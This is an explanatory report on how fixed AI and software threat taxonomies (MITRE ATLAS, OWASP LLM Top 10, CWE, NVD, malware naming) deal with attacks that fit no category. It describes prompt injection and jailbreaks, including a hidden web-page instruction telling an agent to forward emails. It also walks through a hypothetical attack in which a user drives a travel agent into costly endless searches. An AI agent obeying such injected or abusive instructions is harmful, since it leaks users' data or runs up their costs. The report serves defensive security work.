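# What happens to attacks that fall outside a fixed AI threat taxonomy

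## What is a fixed attack taxonomy, and where can an unlisted attack end up?

A fixed attack taxonomy, or closed list, is a set of named attack categories that stays the same until its maintainers publish a new version. Its users expect every case to fit one of the categories. Security teams use these lists to plan tests, decide what to monitor for, and sort and count the cases they receive. Several lists now cover attacks on artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially large language models (LLMs) and agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling other software, known as "tools". An unlisted attack is one that no category in the version in use describes.

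### The kinds of list

The lists differ in what a single entry stands for. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) has the narrowest entries, each identifying one vulnerability in one product. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is a flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library. A vendor and a customer can use the identifier to confirm that they mean the same flaw, and the customer can use it to check for a patch. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is broader and lists types of weakness. CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command, and many CVE entries point to it.

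ATT&CK and ATLAS describe what attackers do, whichever flaw they use. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATT&CK for computer systems in general and ATLAS for AI systems. Each has tactics, which are an attacker's goals at a given stage (getting in, stealing data), and techniques, which are ways of reaching those goals. The October 2026 version of ATT&CK for company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). The May 2026 release of ATLAS has 16 tactics and roughly 101 techniques, or about 170 with sub-techniques, according to *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry by the training company CyberDefenders.

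A fixed taxonomy is fixed only between releases. In April 2026, MITRE ATT&CK split the tactic Defense Evasion into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment (*Updates*, April 2026). A team that filed a case under Defense Evasion in March would have had to file an identical case under a different tactic in May.

The OWASP LLM Top 10, by contrast, is meant to set priorities. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of web security risks, ranks ten risks of applications built on language models, and has published editions in 2023, 2025 and 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the 2026 risks. Prompt injection comes first, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information and then excessive agency (giving a model too much power to act). The other seven, not in rank order, are misinformation, improper output handling, unbounded consumption (runaway use of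 computing power or money), poisoned data and models, supply chain risks, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which an application stores text for searching), and hidden context exposure (an attacker reading text not meant for users).

Software applies the last kind of list without a person involved. A guard model is a separate classifier that screens a language model's inputs or outputs. Its developers usually train it on a set of labels, such as violent crime, self-harm or privacy. Meta's Llama Guard models, for instance, mark a text as safe or unsafe and add a category code if it is unsafe. A guard model can only return the answers its developers defined, whereas an analyst reading the OWASP list can notice that a case fits badly.

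### Attacks, rules, alerts and incidents

Nearly every list of AI attacks includes prompt injection and jailbreaks. Prompt injection is text that a language model receives as data but follows as an instruction, such as a line hidden in a web page telling an agent to forward the user's emails. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training was meant to prevent. The exact definitions vary between lists. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines prompt injection as exploiting the way an application joins untrusted input to a prompt written by someone more trusted. That definition also covers "direct" injection, which the user types in. The jailbreak entry in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) includes not only inputs but also changes to a model's weights, the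 learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

A detection rule is a condition that software checks against logs or traffic, such as more than twenty failed logins from one address in a minute. When a rule matches, the software sends an alert to a person or to a queue that a person reads. An incident is one or more events that an organisation judges harmful or threatening enough to need a response. Most alerts never become incidents, and some incidents are discovered without an alert, for example through a customer's phone call or an odd invoice.

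### What a shared list gains its users

Teams adopt these lists for good reasons. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a note based on the consultancy's own work, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes security teams using the OWASP list as a coverage checklist when they model threats and test their own systems by attacking them. Shared names also let people connect separate work. OWASP (2026) maps its ten risks to NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS and CWE, so a developer who starts from one list can find the related entries in the others.

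A checklist helps only with the attacks it covers, and the maintainers claim less coverage than some users do. Vassilev and colleagues offer the NIST taxonomy as a common language for a fast-moving field and write that its terms and definitions are "not intended to be exhaustive". Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, argue that ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy and the OWASP lists each cover only some of the threats. They work for a vendor and are presenting a rival framework, with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. In their comparison, it is the only framework to get a "yes" in all seven rows. Some of the marks look harsh. They give ATLAS a "no" for multi-agent systems and tools, yet ATLAS has had an entry on abusing an agent's tools since October 2023, and MITRE (2026) has since reported adding more than 45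 techniques and sub-techniques in a project to extend ATLAS's coverage of agents and language models. Their general point about incomplete coverage still holds, since NIST's own authors concede it.

### Three ways of falling outside a list

An attack may use a new method but still fit an existing category. The ATLAS entry for jailbreaks describes nine common strategies, including role-play, translation into code or another language, and slow escalation over many turns, but does not limit the category to them. An analyst could still classify a tenth strategy as a jailbreak, but detection rules and guard models may fail to detect it because their developers had only the earlier nine to work from.

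An attack in a new category is unlisted in the strict sense, and it is a harder case because the analyst has no name for it either. Whether an attack counts as a new method or a new category depends on how finely the maintainers have divided the list. Since May 2021, ATLAS has had an entry for Cost Harvesting, which means running up a victim's bill for AI services. The sub-technique Agentic Resource Consumption, in which the attacker gets an agent to run up the bill through its own tool calls, dates only from 30 March 2026. Someone who encountered that attack in 2025 could reasonably have called it either a new kind of cost harvesting or a new kind of attack.

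Other events fall outside a taxonomy's scope altogether, however fine its categories are. All sixteen tactics in ATLAS begin with "The adversary is", so none covers an agent that does the same damage as an attacker because of a bug or while pursuing a task. In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues also exclude failures that occur without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. This limit is sensible for a catalogue of attacks, but it becomes a problem when a company uses the catalogue as its only list of things that can go wrong, because the company may not know at first whether an attacker is involved.

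### Five outcomes, and one invented attack

An unlisted attack has five possible outcomes. An analyst may file it under the nearest existing category (a forced fit) or under a residual category such as "other" or "unknown". It may leave a record with no category. It may set off an alarm that doesn't specify the type of attack. Or it may go undetected. One attack can have more than one of these outcomes in sequence, since an alarm goes off during the attack and an analyst files it afterwards.

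A hypothetical travel company has an agent that answers customers and looks up fares through a paid search service. Its list of threats has four categories: prompt injection, data leakage, poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from or looks up) and harmful content. On a Friday evening, an attacker opens an account and asks the agent for the cheapest fare between two cities on any date in the coming year, from any nearby airport, and tells it to recheck each result until the prices stop changing. The prices keep changing, so the agent keeps searching. Each search costs the company five cents, so at ten searches a second the agent spends $1,800 an hour, or $108,000 over a 60-hour weekend.

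None of the four categories describes this. A user openly gave the request as an instruction, so no data was passed off as one. Nothing leaked, nobody tampered with any data, and the agent's answers are harmless lists of fares.

Suppose an analyst sees the spending on Monday and has to choose one of the four categories. Prompt injection looks closest, since somebody typed something that made the agent misbehave. Following the company's procedure for prompt injection, staff search the pages the agent read for hidden instructions, find none, and add the attacker's wording to a filter. The agent still has no spending limit, so the same request in other words will work next weekend. The quarterly figures show one more prompt injection, and a manager reading them may buy a better injection filter.

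If the menu has a fifth option, "other", the analyst can at least avoid a false label. But "other" has no procedure attached, so the response depends on who is on duty and how curious they are. The case is then filed with unrelated ones, such as a lost laptop or a misdirected email. When a second billing attack arrives in the spring, another analyst also files it under "other", and the company has two cases of the same attack that nobody has compared.

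The security team may also hear nothing, while the finance department opens a ticket that reads "search invoice forty times normal, please explain" and nobody fills in the category field. The ticket has more useful detail than either label would have given, and someone who knows what to search for can find it. But a blank field may mean that no category fits or that nobody has looked yet, and a report that counts cases by category leaves out both kinds of case.

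An alert on hourly spending would have fired on Friday night with a message such as "search costs above limit". The engineer on call could then have cut the agent off from the search service without knowing whether the cause was an attacker, a bug or a holiday rush. The alert responds to an effect, so it needs no category for the attack, but someone must have thought to measure spending and someone must be responsible for responding. On Monday, someone would still have to file the case, and it might become a forced fit.

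Without that alert, every search looks like the work the company built the agent to do. No detection rule matches, the guard model passes each message as harmless, and at the end of the month the finance department pays the invoice, attributing the charges to a busy season. The security team records no attacks for the weekend, which on paper is the best result of the five.

The company's list in the example lacked this attack, but several real lists name it. OWASP calls it unbounded consumption, and ATLAS has its two entries. MITRE D3FEND's *Cost Harvesting* repeats the distinction between harvesting, which aims to run up the victim's bill, and hijacking, in which attackers use the victim's computing power for themselves. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists it as *Denial of Wallet via token-expensive or unthrottled agentic calls*. NIST's glossary includes the energy-latency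 attack, which drives up computation and energy use, but the index places it only among attacks on predictive AI, the systems that classify and forecast, and not among those on generative AI. An attack is therefore unlisted relative to a particular version of a particular list, and a team can sometimes find it by checking another. Even a listed attack may have no countermeasures linked to it. D3FEND links attacks to countermeasures through the digital objects that both touch, but its page for this attack, MITRE D3FEND's *Agentic Resource Consumption*, has no such objects yet.

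### Why there is always an "other"

The sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star thought that even a better list would have leftovers. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), they describe a classification as a set of boxes into which people put things in order to do some kind of work. They say an ideal one follows consistent principles, has categories that exclude one another, and is complete. No working system they had examined met all three conditions, and they doubted that any could.

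Their reasons are mostly practical. People disagree about the principles, misunderstand them or mix several together. Some objects fit two categories. Systems are incomplete partly because the people who maintain them may know about an anomaly but find it too expensive, or too difficult politically or bureaucratically, to add. Sometimes they never meant to include it. The International Classification of Diseases, Bowker and Star's main case, is designed as a statistical list and includes only diseases common enough to matter for that purpose. A ranked top-ten list of security risks leaves things out in much the same way.

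Anything left over goes into residual categories, which Star and Bowker (2007), in *Enacting silence*, define as those that a given classification system cannot formally represent. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, describes using them as discarding information that someone has deemed irrelevant, useless or outside the system's purview. This loses the reason something didn't fit. "None of the above" can hold the undiscovered, the shameful and the merely unusual, and nobody can separate them later without going back to the cases. It also loses things that are rare but very important. The Australian and New Zealand classification of occupations had 77 "not elsewhere classified" categories, which its makers used for occupations with few members. By that rule, Star points out, "Prime Minister" belongs in a residual category, and a health system with a similar rule would lose its rare cases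 of bubonic plague.

Star's most serious example is the early years of AIDS. One of the first names for the disease was GRID, for gay-related immune deficiency, and patients who did not match the name, such as health care workers and people who had received blood transfusions, stayed "not elsewhere categorized" for several years. Star also imagines a single adolescent in 1979 with Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that often accompanies AIDS. Such a case would puzzle a doctor who saw it alone. It becomes evidence of an epidemic only when someone compares it with similar cases, and a residual category gives nobody a reason to do that.

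Bowker and Star wrote about medicine, libraries and racial classification under apartheid, so their account applies to computer security by analogy. The problem is worse in security in one respect, because attackers can read ATLAS and the OWASP list, which are public, and look for what is missing, whereas diseases don't deliberately evade the International Classification of Diseases.

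## What did malware naming and vulnerability databases do with cases that fitted nowhere?

Security teams were dealing with cases that fitted no category long before anyone attacked a language model. Researchers have sorted software flaws into types since the 1970s, and antivirus companies have named malicious programs (malware) since the late 1980s. The antivirus companies learned to block programs they could not classify. The people who catalogued vulnerabilities started with categories, could not agree on them, and eventually gave each flaw a number first and a category later.

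### Families and leftovers in the CARO scheme

In 1991 the Computer Anti-virus Researchers Organization (CARO), an informal group of specialists, formed a committee to reduce confusion over virus names. Vesselin Bontchev, one of its three members, later documented its naming scheme. A full name can include a type, a platform, a family and a variant. In W97M/Melissa.A, for example, W97M stands for Word 97 macros, Melissa is the family and A is the first variant that researchers found. Microsoft still uses the CARO scheme to name malware.

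The committee grouped programs by the similarity of their code, because similar programs usually need similar methods of detection and removal. To compare two programs, an analyst takes every string of 12 to 16 bytes in each program, counts how many also occur in the other, scales the counts by the length of the programs, and averages the results. An average above about 0.5 or 0.6 puts the programs in the same family. Unrelated programs usually score 0.05 or less.

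Under CARO's naming scheme, a virus that resembles nothing known starts a new family. The list of types, however, is fixed at ten, including virus, trojan and backdoor, and some programs fit them badly. Researchers had at least three different definitions of a worm, so CARO left worms out and told analysts to file them as viruses. A program that matches several types goes under the one CARO considers worst.

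CARO also created artificial families for trivial viruses, based on a few properties, because inventing a good family name for each one was tedious. SillyC, for instance, holds short viruses that infect only COM files (an old kind of program file), don't stay in memory and have no payload, whether or not their code is related. A virus that nobody had analysed yet could get a temporary name made of an underscore and the number of bytes it added to a file, such as _1234. Bontchev tells analysts to avoid these names where they can, and otherwise to analyse the virus and rename it as soon as possible. A temporary name is more useful than "other" because it records a measurement and marks the case as unfinished, but it is still a weak way to group cases, since many unrelated viruses add the same number of bytes.

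The scheme specified how to build a name but not which name a particular program should have. While there were fewer than 10,000 known programs, the committee settled that itself at antivirus conferences. By the time Bontchev wrote, there were about 250,000, and often more than 5,000 new ones a month. Staff in antivirus laboratories could add detection for a new program quickly, but few of them knew enough about thousands of older programs to classify it. Correcting a name later was also difficult, because it might already be in press releases and printed manuals. Bontchev tells of a user whose scanners found five viruses on her machine: Kampana, Telefonica, Telecom, Antitel and Spanish. When she removed one, the other four disappeared. She thought they were hiding, but all five names belonged to the same virus.

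### Detection without a family name

An antivirus product can block a program without identifying its family. Some detection rules match code that many malicious programs share, and others, called heuristics, look for suspicious behaviour or structure. Machine-learning models give programs a score. If any of these methods flags a program, the product can quarantine it under a generic name.

*ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the result with an invented report in which nine products scan the same file. Six identify its family but use four names for it: Andromeda, Androm, Gamarue and Wauchos. Another reports only a generic trojan and backdoor, one reports "Malware" with a score of 99, and a heuristic in the ninth wrongly assigns the file to a different family, Zbot. All nine would have protected the user, but only the ninth would have misled an analyst trying to find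 out what else the program might do.

Some names that look like malware families are residual categories. According to Joyce and colleagues, Bitdefender uses "Razy", McAfee uses "Artemis" and Baidu uses "WisdomEyes" when they cannot determine a more specific family. The word "trojan" used to mean a program that tricked users by pretending to be something else, but Sebastián and Caballero (2020) found in *AVClass2* that antivirus companies now use it as the default for anything without a more specific class. Sebastián and Caballero's own software treats the word as carrying no information.

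A catch-all label that looks like a family name can distort research that relies on the labels. For 1,196 malware samples, *Beyond Labeling* (2019) compares family names from YARA rules, which analysts write to match patterns in files, with names from a consensus of antivirus labels. The YARA rules put 29 samples in a single family, Zeus-VM-AES. The antivirus consensus gave ten of them to Razy, divided fifteen among six other names and found no family for four. Someone using the antivirus labels would have counted Razy as the largest family in the group, even though the name mostly means that Bitdefender had no better one.

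### The end of the Common Malware Enumeration

In 2005 the US government tried to solve the malware naming problem by numbering threats. US-CERT, the federal computer emergency team, headed the Common Malware Enumeration (CME), and MITRE ran it. *The Common Malware Enumeration (CME) initiative* (Kuo and Beck, 2005) presented it as an effort to give each threat a unique identifier. The identifier would let customers see when several products had found the same program, as CVE numbers already did for vulnerabilities, and vendors would not have to agree on a family. *CME RIP* (Seltzer, 2008) describes a program that one company called Win32.DlWreck and another called W32/Vidlo.P, while Symantec used the generic name Download.Trojan.

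Antivirus researchers had doubts from the start. At a 2005 presentation covered by eWeek, Bontchev called the plan "impossible to achieve". He said that 73 percent of vulnerabilities had lacked a CVE number when he last looked, and that there were far more viruses than vulnerabilities to number. MITRE limited the effort to large outbreaks, but the list stopped at 39 entries, the last from January 2007.

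MITRE's *Common Malware Enumeration (CME)* attributes the closure to a change in the threat. From late 2006, attackers moved from worldwide outbreaks to smaller, targeted ones, so the general public had less need of common names. Seltzer agrees that large outbreaks had become rare, but he also describes a problem that CME would have had anyway. People are most confused about new malware in the first hours or days, but MITRE could not decide whether it deserved a number until the size of the outbreak was clear, and by then the crisis was usually over. Vulnerabilities are easier to number because whoever discloses one normally publishes a description, and often a patch, whereas malware arrives unannounced. The volume of malware was also a problem. A Kaspersky researcher told Seltzer that the company was receiving tens of thousands of unique samples a day.

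MITRE moved the work into Malware Attribute Enumeration and Characterization (MAEC), a standard language for describing malware. Sebastián and Caballero report that few organisations adopted it, because its predefined vocabulary did not always match what analysts needed, required frequent updates and was bound to be incomplete. The vocabulary also had no entries for malware families.

### How many samples have no family name

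Researchers who need family names for thousands or millions of files usually combine the labels of many antivirus products. They get the labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans each submitted file with dozens of products. The usual tool for combining them is AVClass, which splits each label into words, discards generic ones, merges different names for the same family, and returns the most likely name. *Beyond the Virus* (2020) explains that if no name is left, AVClass puts the file in its own group, labeled with the file's hash, a string computed from its contents. This avoids grouping unrelated files that have no family name, but it also puts two samples of the same unknown family in separate groups.

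The share of samples without a family name varies greatly between collections. In the set of 1,196 samples, AVClass found no family for 101, or 8.4%. Its successor AVClass2 named 97.8% of a research collection from 2012 and 98.9% of one from 2016, but only 64.3% of the samples in a VirusTotal feed, according to *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022). The feed also includes many files that no product detects as malicious, some of them presumably harmless, so its figure is not directly comparable. Age probably also explains part of the difference. Products relabel files as analysts learn more, so files in an old collection have had years to be named.

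A name in the output may also be less informative than it looks. AVClass2 used 74,360 distinct names for the feed, while the list that Sebastián and Caballero supply with the program has 894 families. For rarer families, the program may return a signature number or the label of a variant, which groups similar files but gives an analyst no other information. Different sources also do not often agree on names. In *Beyond Labeling*, only three family names appeared in both the YARA rules and the antivirus consensus, and the samples in each YARA family had an average of 4.2 different antivirus names.

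Joyce and colleagues tested ClarAVy, their tool for combining the labels of different antivirus products, on MOTIF, a malware collection whose families researchers had established from published threat reports. In 18.64% of the scan reports, no product gave the true family, so no method of voting could have recovered it from those labels.

A voting method also needs a rule for names that only one company uses, since such a name may be a mistake or the first report of a new family. ClarAVy changes a family name to "unknown" if fewer than three unrelated products use it and it is not another name for a known family. This removes a lot of noise, including names that companies copied from one another, but it also removes new families until other companies start using their names. AVClass2 keeps such a name and marks its category as unknown. Sebastián and Caballero call a closed taxonomy of all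 malware concepts "a futile effort", so they built theirs to accept new terms, with a separate module that works out where the terms belong based on which ones occur together. If nearly every file with a new family name also has the label "ransomware", for example, the module proposes a rule linking the two. New names therefore stay in the list long enough for someone to study them, but the list is longer and messier.

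### Early taxonomies of software flaws

Vulnerability researchers at first hoped that a good classification would show programmers where to look for undiscovered flaws.

Two American projects of the 1970s classified security flaws in operating systems. Research in Secured Operating Systems (RISOS), which published its main report in 1976, divided flaws into seven classes. Six described particular mistakes, such as failing to check the values a program receives. The seventh, "exploitable logic error", held whatever did not fit the other six. The Protection Analysis project, which finished in 1978, collected more than 100 flaws from six operating systems and looked for patterns that people with little security expertise could search for in other code. Its final scheme had four main classes, which covered errors in the boundaries between programs, the checking of data, the order and timing of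 operations, and the choice of operation.

In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994), Carl Landwehr and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory classified 50 flaws separately by how each got into the system, when it got in, and where it was. Each flaw therefore had three labels, which preserved more information than one. The scheme still needed catch-all classes, including one for "other exploitable logic error". Taimur Aslam, in a 1995 thesis at Purdue University on flaws in Unix, tried to remove the analyst's discretion. He wrote a series of yes-or-no questions for each class, so that two people answering them about the same flaw should reach the same result.

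In 1996 Matt Bishop and David Bailey argued, in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, that existing schemes failed at their basic task of giving each flaw one class, because the class depended on the level at which an analyst viewed the flaw. One of their examples was a flaw in xterm, a Unix terminal program that ran with an administrator's powers and could write a log of the user's session. Before opening the log file, xterm checked that the user had permission to write to it. After the check but before xterm opened the file, an attacker could replace it with a link to the system's password file, which xterm would then overwrite.

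An analyst looking at xterm would see a timing error, since the program should have checked and opened the file in a single step. One looking at the operating system might see a naming error, since the same file name referred to two different files a moment apart. Both descriptions are correct, and each suggests a different repair. The other example, a program called fingerd, didn't check the length of requests, so an overlong one could overwrite memory and make the computer run the attacker's instructions. This flaw can be described as a missing input check in the program or as the operating system's failure to keep data from running as code.

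The xterm flaw fits several classes, which is a different problem from having no category. The analyst's point of view decides which class it goes into, so counts by class partly reflect how the analysts looked at the flaws. Aslam's yes-or-no questions can make analysts more consistent by fixing the point of view in advance, but the answer will still be unhelpful to people who need a different point of view.

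### A number before a category

David Mann and Steven Christey faced this problem in practice at MITRE in the late 1990s. MITRE used several security tools, each with its own vulnerability database, and it was hard to tell which entries matched. One tool might have a single entry for a group of flaws that another listed separately. Merging the databases under a common taxonomy would have required everyone to agree on the categories first. In *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (1999), Mann and Christey instead proposed a list that would give each flaw a standard name, regardless of how anyone classified it.

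MITRE published the first CVE list later that year, with 321 entries. An entry had an identifier, a short description and some references, but no type, so a flaw that fitted no known type could still get a number and be tracked from disclosure to patch. To add an entry, people only had to agree on whether two reports concerned the same flaw, which is much easier than agreeing on its type. It still takes judgment to decide whether two similar bugs in a product count as one entry or two.

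MITRE released the first draft of CWE, a separate list of weakness types, in 2006, after years of sorting CVE entries into groups. Because the lists are separate, MITRE can add, split or rename a weakness type without changing any vulnerability's CVE number. If an analyst files a flaw under the wrong CWE entry, somebody can correct the classification, and every advisory that cites the CVE number remains valid. A team that records an attack only as "prompt injection" has no separate identifier for it if that label turns out to be wrong.

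The effect that Bishop and Bailey described persisted under CWE. An undated post on Vulners, a vulnerability search service, gives two examples from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where NIST adds CWE entries to CVE records. NVD analysts chose "input validation" for a flaw that let attackers run their own code in the Unity game editor, and "buffer errors" for Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let attackers read private data from the memory of web servers. Both labels describe the programmer's mistake. The post's author wanted to know what an attacker could do, and found the labels close to useless for that purpose. A developer trying to avoid the same mistakes would probably prefer the NVD's choices.

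### What "Other" and "noinfo" mean

The NVD has two placeholders for records without a CWE entry. The NVD uses only a subset of CWE, and NVD-CWE-Other marks weaknesses outside that subset. NVD-CWE-noinfo marks records whose published details are too thin for an analyst to choose an entry. Separating them is an improvement on a single "other", because a better list might help with the first group but not with the second. A record can also have neither a CWE entry nor a placeholder.

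The post on Vulners includes a count, made around 2018, of how often each occurred:

| CWE field in the NVD record | Records | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| One CWE entry | 57,408 | 62.7% |
| NVD-CWE-Other | 26,304 | 28.7% |
| NVD-CWE-noinfo | 6,490 | 7.1% |
| More than one CWE entry | 978 | 1.1% |
| Empty | 399 | 0.4% |

The rows add up to 91,579 records, and 36% of them had no real category. Rapid7's *CVE 100K*, written when CVE reached its 100,000th entry in April 2018, puts the share without a CWE entry at about half. The two analyses probably covered different records or treated the placeholders differently, so a range of a third to a half is safer than either figure.

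A large part of the 26,304 flaws in "Other" may date from before the categories existed, so the figure does not measure how many flaws defied classification. The NVD began using CWE only in September 2007, according to NIST's *NVD News* (2024), and by then CVE already had more than 20,000 entries. Jericho, in *Has CWE Jumped the Shark?*, suspects that nobody went back to add CWE entries to many of the old records. If so, "Other" includes many flaws that an analyst could have classified quickly.

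Flaws also ended up under "Other" because NVD analysts worked for years with a small selection of CWE, which could omit a flaw's exact match in the full list. NIST broadened the selection in July 2016 and updated it again in September 2019. The current subset, CWE-1003, has roughly 130 of the more than 900 weaknesses in CWE.

Risk Based Prioritization's *CWE Counts*, which charts the CWE entries of all published CVE records over time, shows that the NVD's use of placeholders has fallen sharply in recent years. Nearly all the entries that analysts do assign are in the CWE-1003 subset. In 2024, however, the number of records with no CWE value at all rose sharply. Unlike a placeholder, which records an analyst's decision, an empty field usually means that no analyst has made one.

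### Spectre, Meltdown and the missing hardware categories

Sometimes the category did not exist. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of attacks on computer processors. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. It discards the results if the guess was wrong, but the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small and fast memory. An attacker can read those traces by measuring how long memory takes to respond, and can use them to work out passwords or other secrets even if the software under attack contains no mistakes.

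CWE then listed only software weaknesses, so it had no category that fitted the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. The flaws still got CVE numbers immediately (CVE-2017-5753 and CVE-2017-5715 for Spectre, CVE-2017-5754 for Meltdown), and makers of processors, operating systems and browsers used them to coordinate their patches. The NVD filed the flaws under general categories for leaked information, which described their consequence but not their cause.

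MITRE filled the gap in stages. Within a few months it added CWE-1037, which covers processor optimisations that remove or change a protection the developer built into the software. The entry lists Spectre and Meltdown as examples, but it is written from the software developer's point of view and is of little use to chip designers. In February 2020, version 4.0 of CWE added hardware design as a separate subject, with about thirty weaknesses. MITRE did not publish entries specifically for leaks through instructions that a processor runs early and then discards until February 2024, when it released four, developed with Intel, AMD, Arm and others. By then Spectre and Meltdown had been public for six years, and researchers had found many variants.

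New entries don't automatically get used, either. In February 2025 Jericho listed 265 CWE entries, 27% of the 965 total, that had never been assigned to a vulnerability. The list includes two of the four entries from 2024, CWE-1420 and CWE-1421, as well as the new entry for prompt injection. Jericho takes the number of unused entries as a sign that MITRE is creating categories for their own sake. That seems fair for some older entries, such as CWE-33, which covers one way of writing a file path with four dots. It is less convincing for entries that were only months old, because they appeared just as the NVD was falling behind and had few analysts to assign them.

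### The NVD backlog, 2024 to 2026

The NVD copies each new CVE record within about an hour. Contractors then add a severity score, a list of affected products, a CWE entry and references, a process that NIST calls enrichment. The contract for this work lapsed in February 2024, and NIST announced "some temporary delays in analysis efforts". In one month early that year, its analysts analyzed 199 of the 3,370 vulnerabilities submitted, according to The Record (2024).

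In May 2024, NIST expected to clear its backlog of unprocessed records by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. In November it had a full team of analysts again but admitted that the estimate had been optimistic, partly because its systems could not efficiently import data from other organisations. In March 2025 it reported that submissions had risen 32% in 2024 and that the backlog was still growing (Nextgov/FCW, *NIST’s vulnerability database logjam is still growing despite attempts to clear it*, 2025). The backlog had reached 25,000 records that month, up from about 17,000 the previous August (Infosecurity Magazine, *NVD Revamps Operations as Vulnerability Reporting Surges*). NIST then gave low priority to vulnerabilities from before 2018 (Security Boulevard, *NIST Deprioritizes Pre-2018 CVEs as Backlog Struggles Continue*, 2025).

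The most detailed account of the failure is the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). The inspectors calculated that NIST would have needed to process about 6,200 records a month to meet its September 2024 deadline, and found that it had never processed more than 5,000 in a month. NIST had no strategic plan for the database, and the backlog grew from about 13,000 records at the start of June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

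On 15 April 2026 NIST announced that it would stop trying to analyse every vulnerability. It had been unable to clear its backlog and would move all unprocessed records from before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled" (NIST, 2026). It had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. "Our ability to keep up is just not there", the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that day, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST now gives priority to vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit and to those in software that the federal government uses or that NIST defines as critical.

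The volume has risen further since then. The inspectors projected that the 2026 total would pass 60,000, and a forecaster at Cisco expected about 70,000. It had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise the database, including how to use AI, with replies due by 13 October, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026).

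Very little of this backlog comes from flaws that CWE cannot describe. The inspectors estimated that severity scores and product lists took up 80% of the analysts' time, which leaves at most a fifth for choosing a CWE entry and finding references. Until a change to NIST's system in March 2025, analysts also had to complete every field before they could publish a record, so even an ordinary SQL injection flaw could sit without a category because nobody had finished listing the affected product versions.

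An empty field in the NVD also doesn't prove that nobody has classified the flaw. The NVD also displays CWE entries supplied by the organisations that issue CVE numbers and by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which began its own enrichment programme in May 2024. The NVD's own analysis can shrink while other information remains, as happened with severity scores. Poleg (2026), in *Share of published vulnerabilities NVD has rated*, calculates that the NVD scored over 90% of new records in early 2024 and about an eighth by mid-2026, although most records still had a score from whoever reported the flaw. In April 2026 NIST chose to stop routinely scoring flaws that already have a score, so the fall overstates the loss of capacity.

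More analysts would fill more fields, but perhaps not consistently. The inspectors had 69 vulnerabilities each scored for severity by two specialists, and the two ratings were identical for only eight. They did not repeat the test for CWE entries, but Bishop and Bailey's argument gives some reason to expect disagreement there too, since the choice of weakness also depends on how the analyst sees the flaw.

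The new priorities make sense for a database that cannot analyse everything, but they are a poor way to discover new kinds of flaw. A strange vulnerability in a little-used product is likely to get the lowest priority, unless attackers are already exploiting it or someone emails NIST to request an analysis. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. Every NVD record does have a status, so a researcher looking for gaps in CWE can set aside the records marked "Not Scheduled", which nobody at NIST has examined, and start with the much smaller number that an analyst read and filed under NVD-CWE-Other.

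## How have the LLM security lists changed since 2023?

The maintainers of the LLM security lists handle far fewer entries than NIST's analysts. Their difficulty is deciding, at each revision, whether a new attack needs its own category, fits an existing one or can wait.

### Three editions of the OWASP list

OWASP published the first edition of its LLM Top 10 in August 2023, the 2025 edition in November 2024 and the 2026 edition in August 2026. The table lists each category under its latest name and gives its rank in the three editions.

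| Category | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | Same name and rank throughout |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 | Reordered in 2025 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 | Reordered twice |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 | Renamed in 2025 (was supply chain vulnerabilities); reordered twice |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 | Renamed in 2025 (was training data poisoning); reordered twice |
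| Unbounded consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 | Renamed in 2025 (was model denial of service) and merged with part of model theft; reordered twice |
| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 | Renamed in 2025 (was overreliance); reordered in 2026 |
| Hidden context exposure | – | 7 | 8 | Added in 2025 as system prompt leakage; renamed and reordered in 2026 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 | Added in 2025; reordered in 2026 |
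| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 | Renamed in 2025 (was insecure output handling); reordered twice |
| Insecure plugin design | 7 | – | – | Removed in 2025 |
| Model theft | 10 | – | – | Removed in 2025; partly merged into unbounded consumption |

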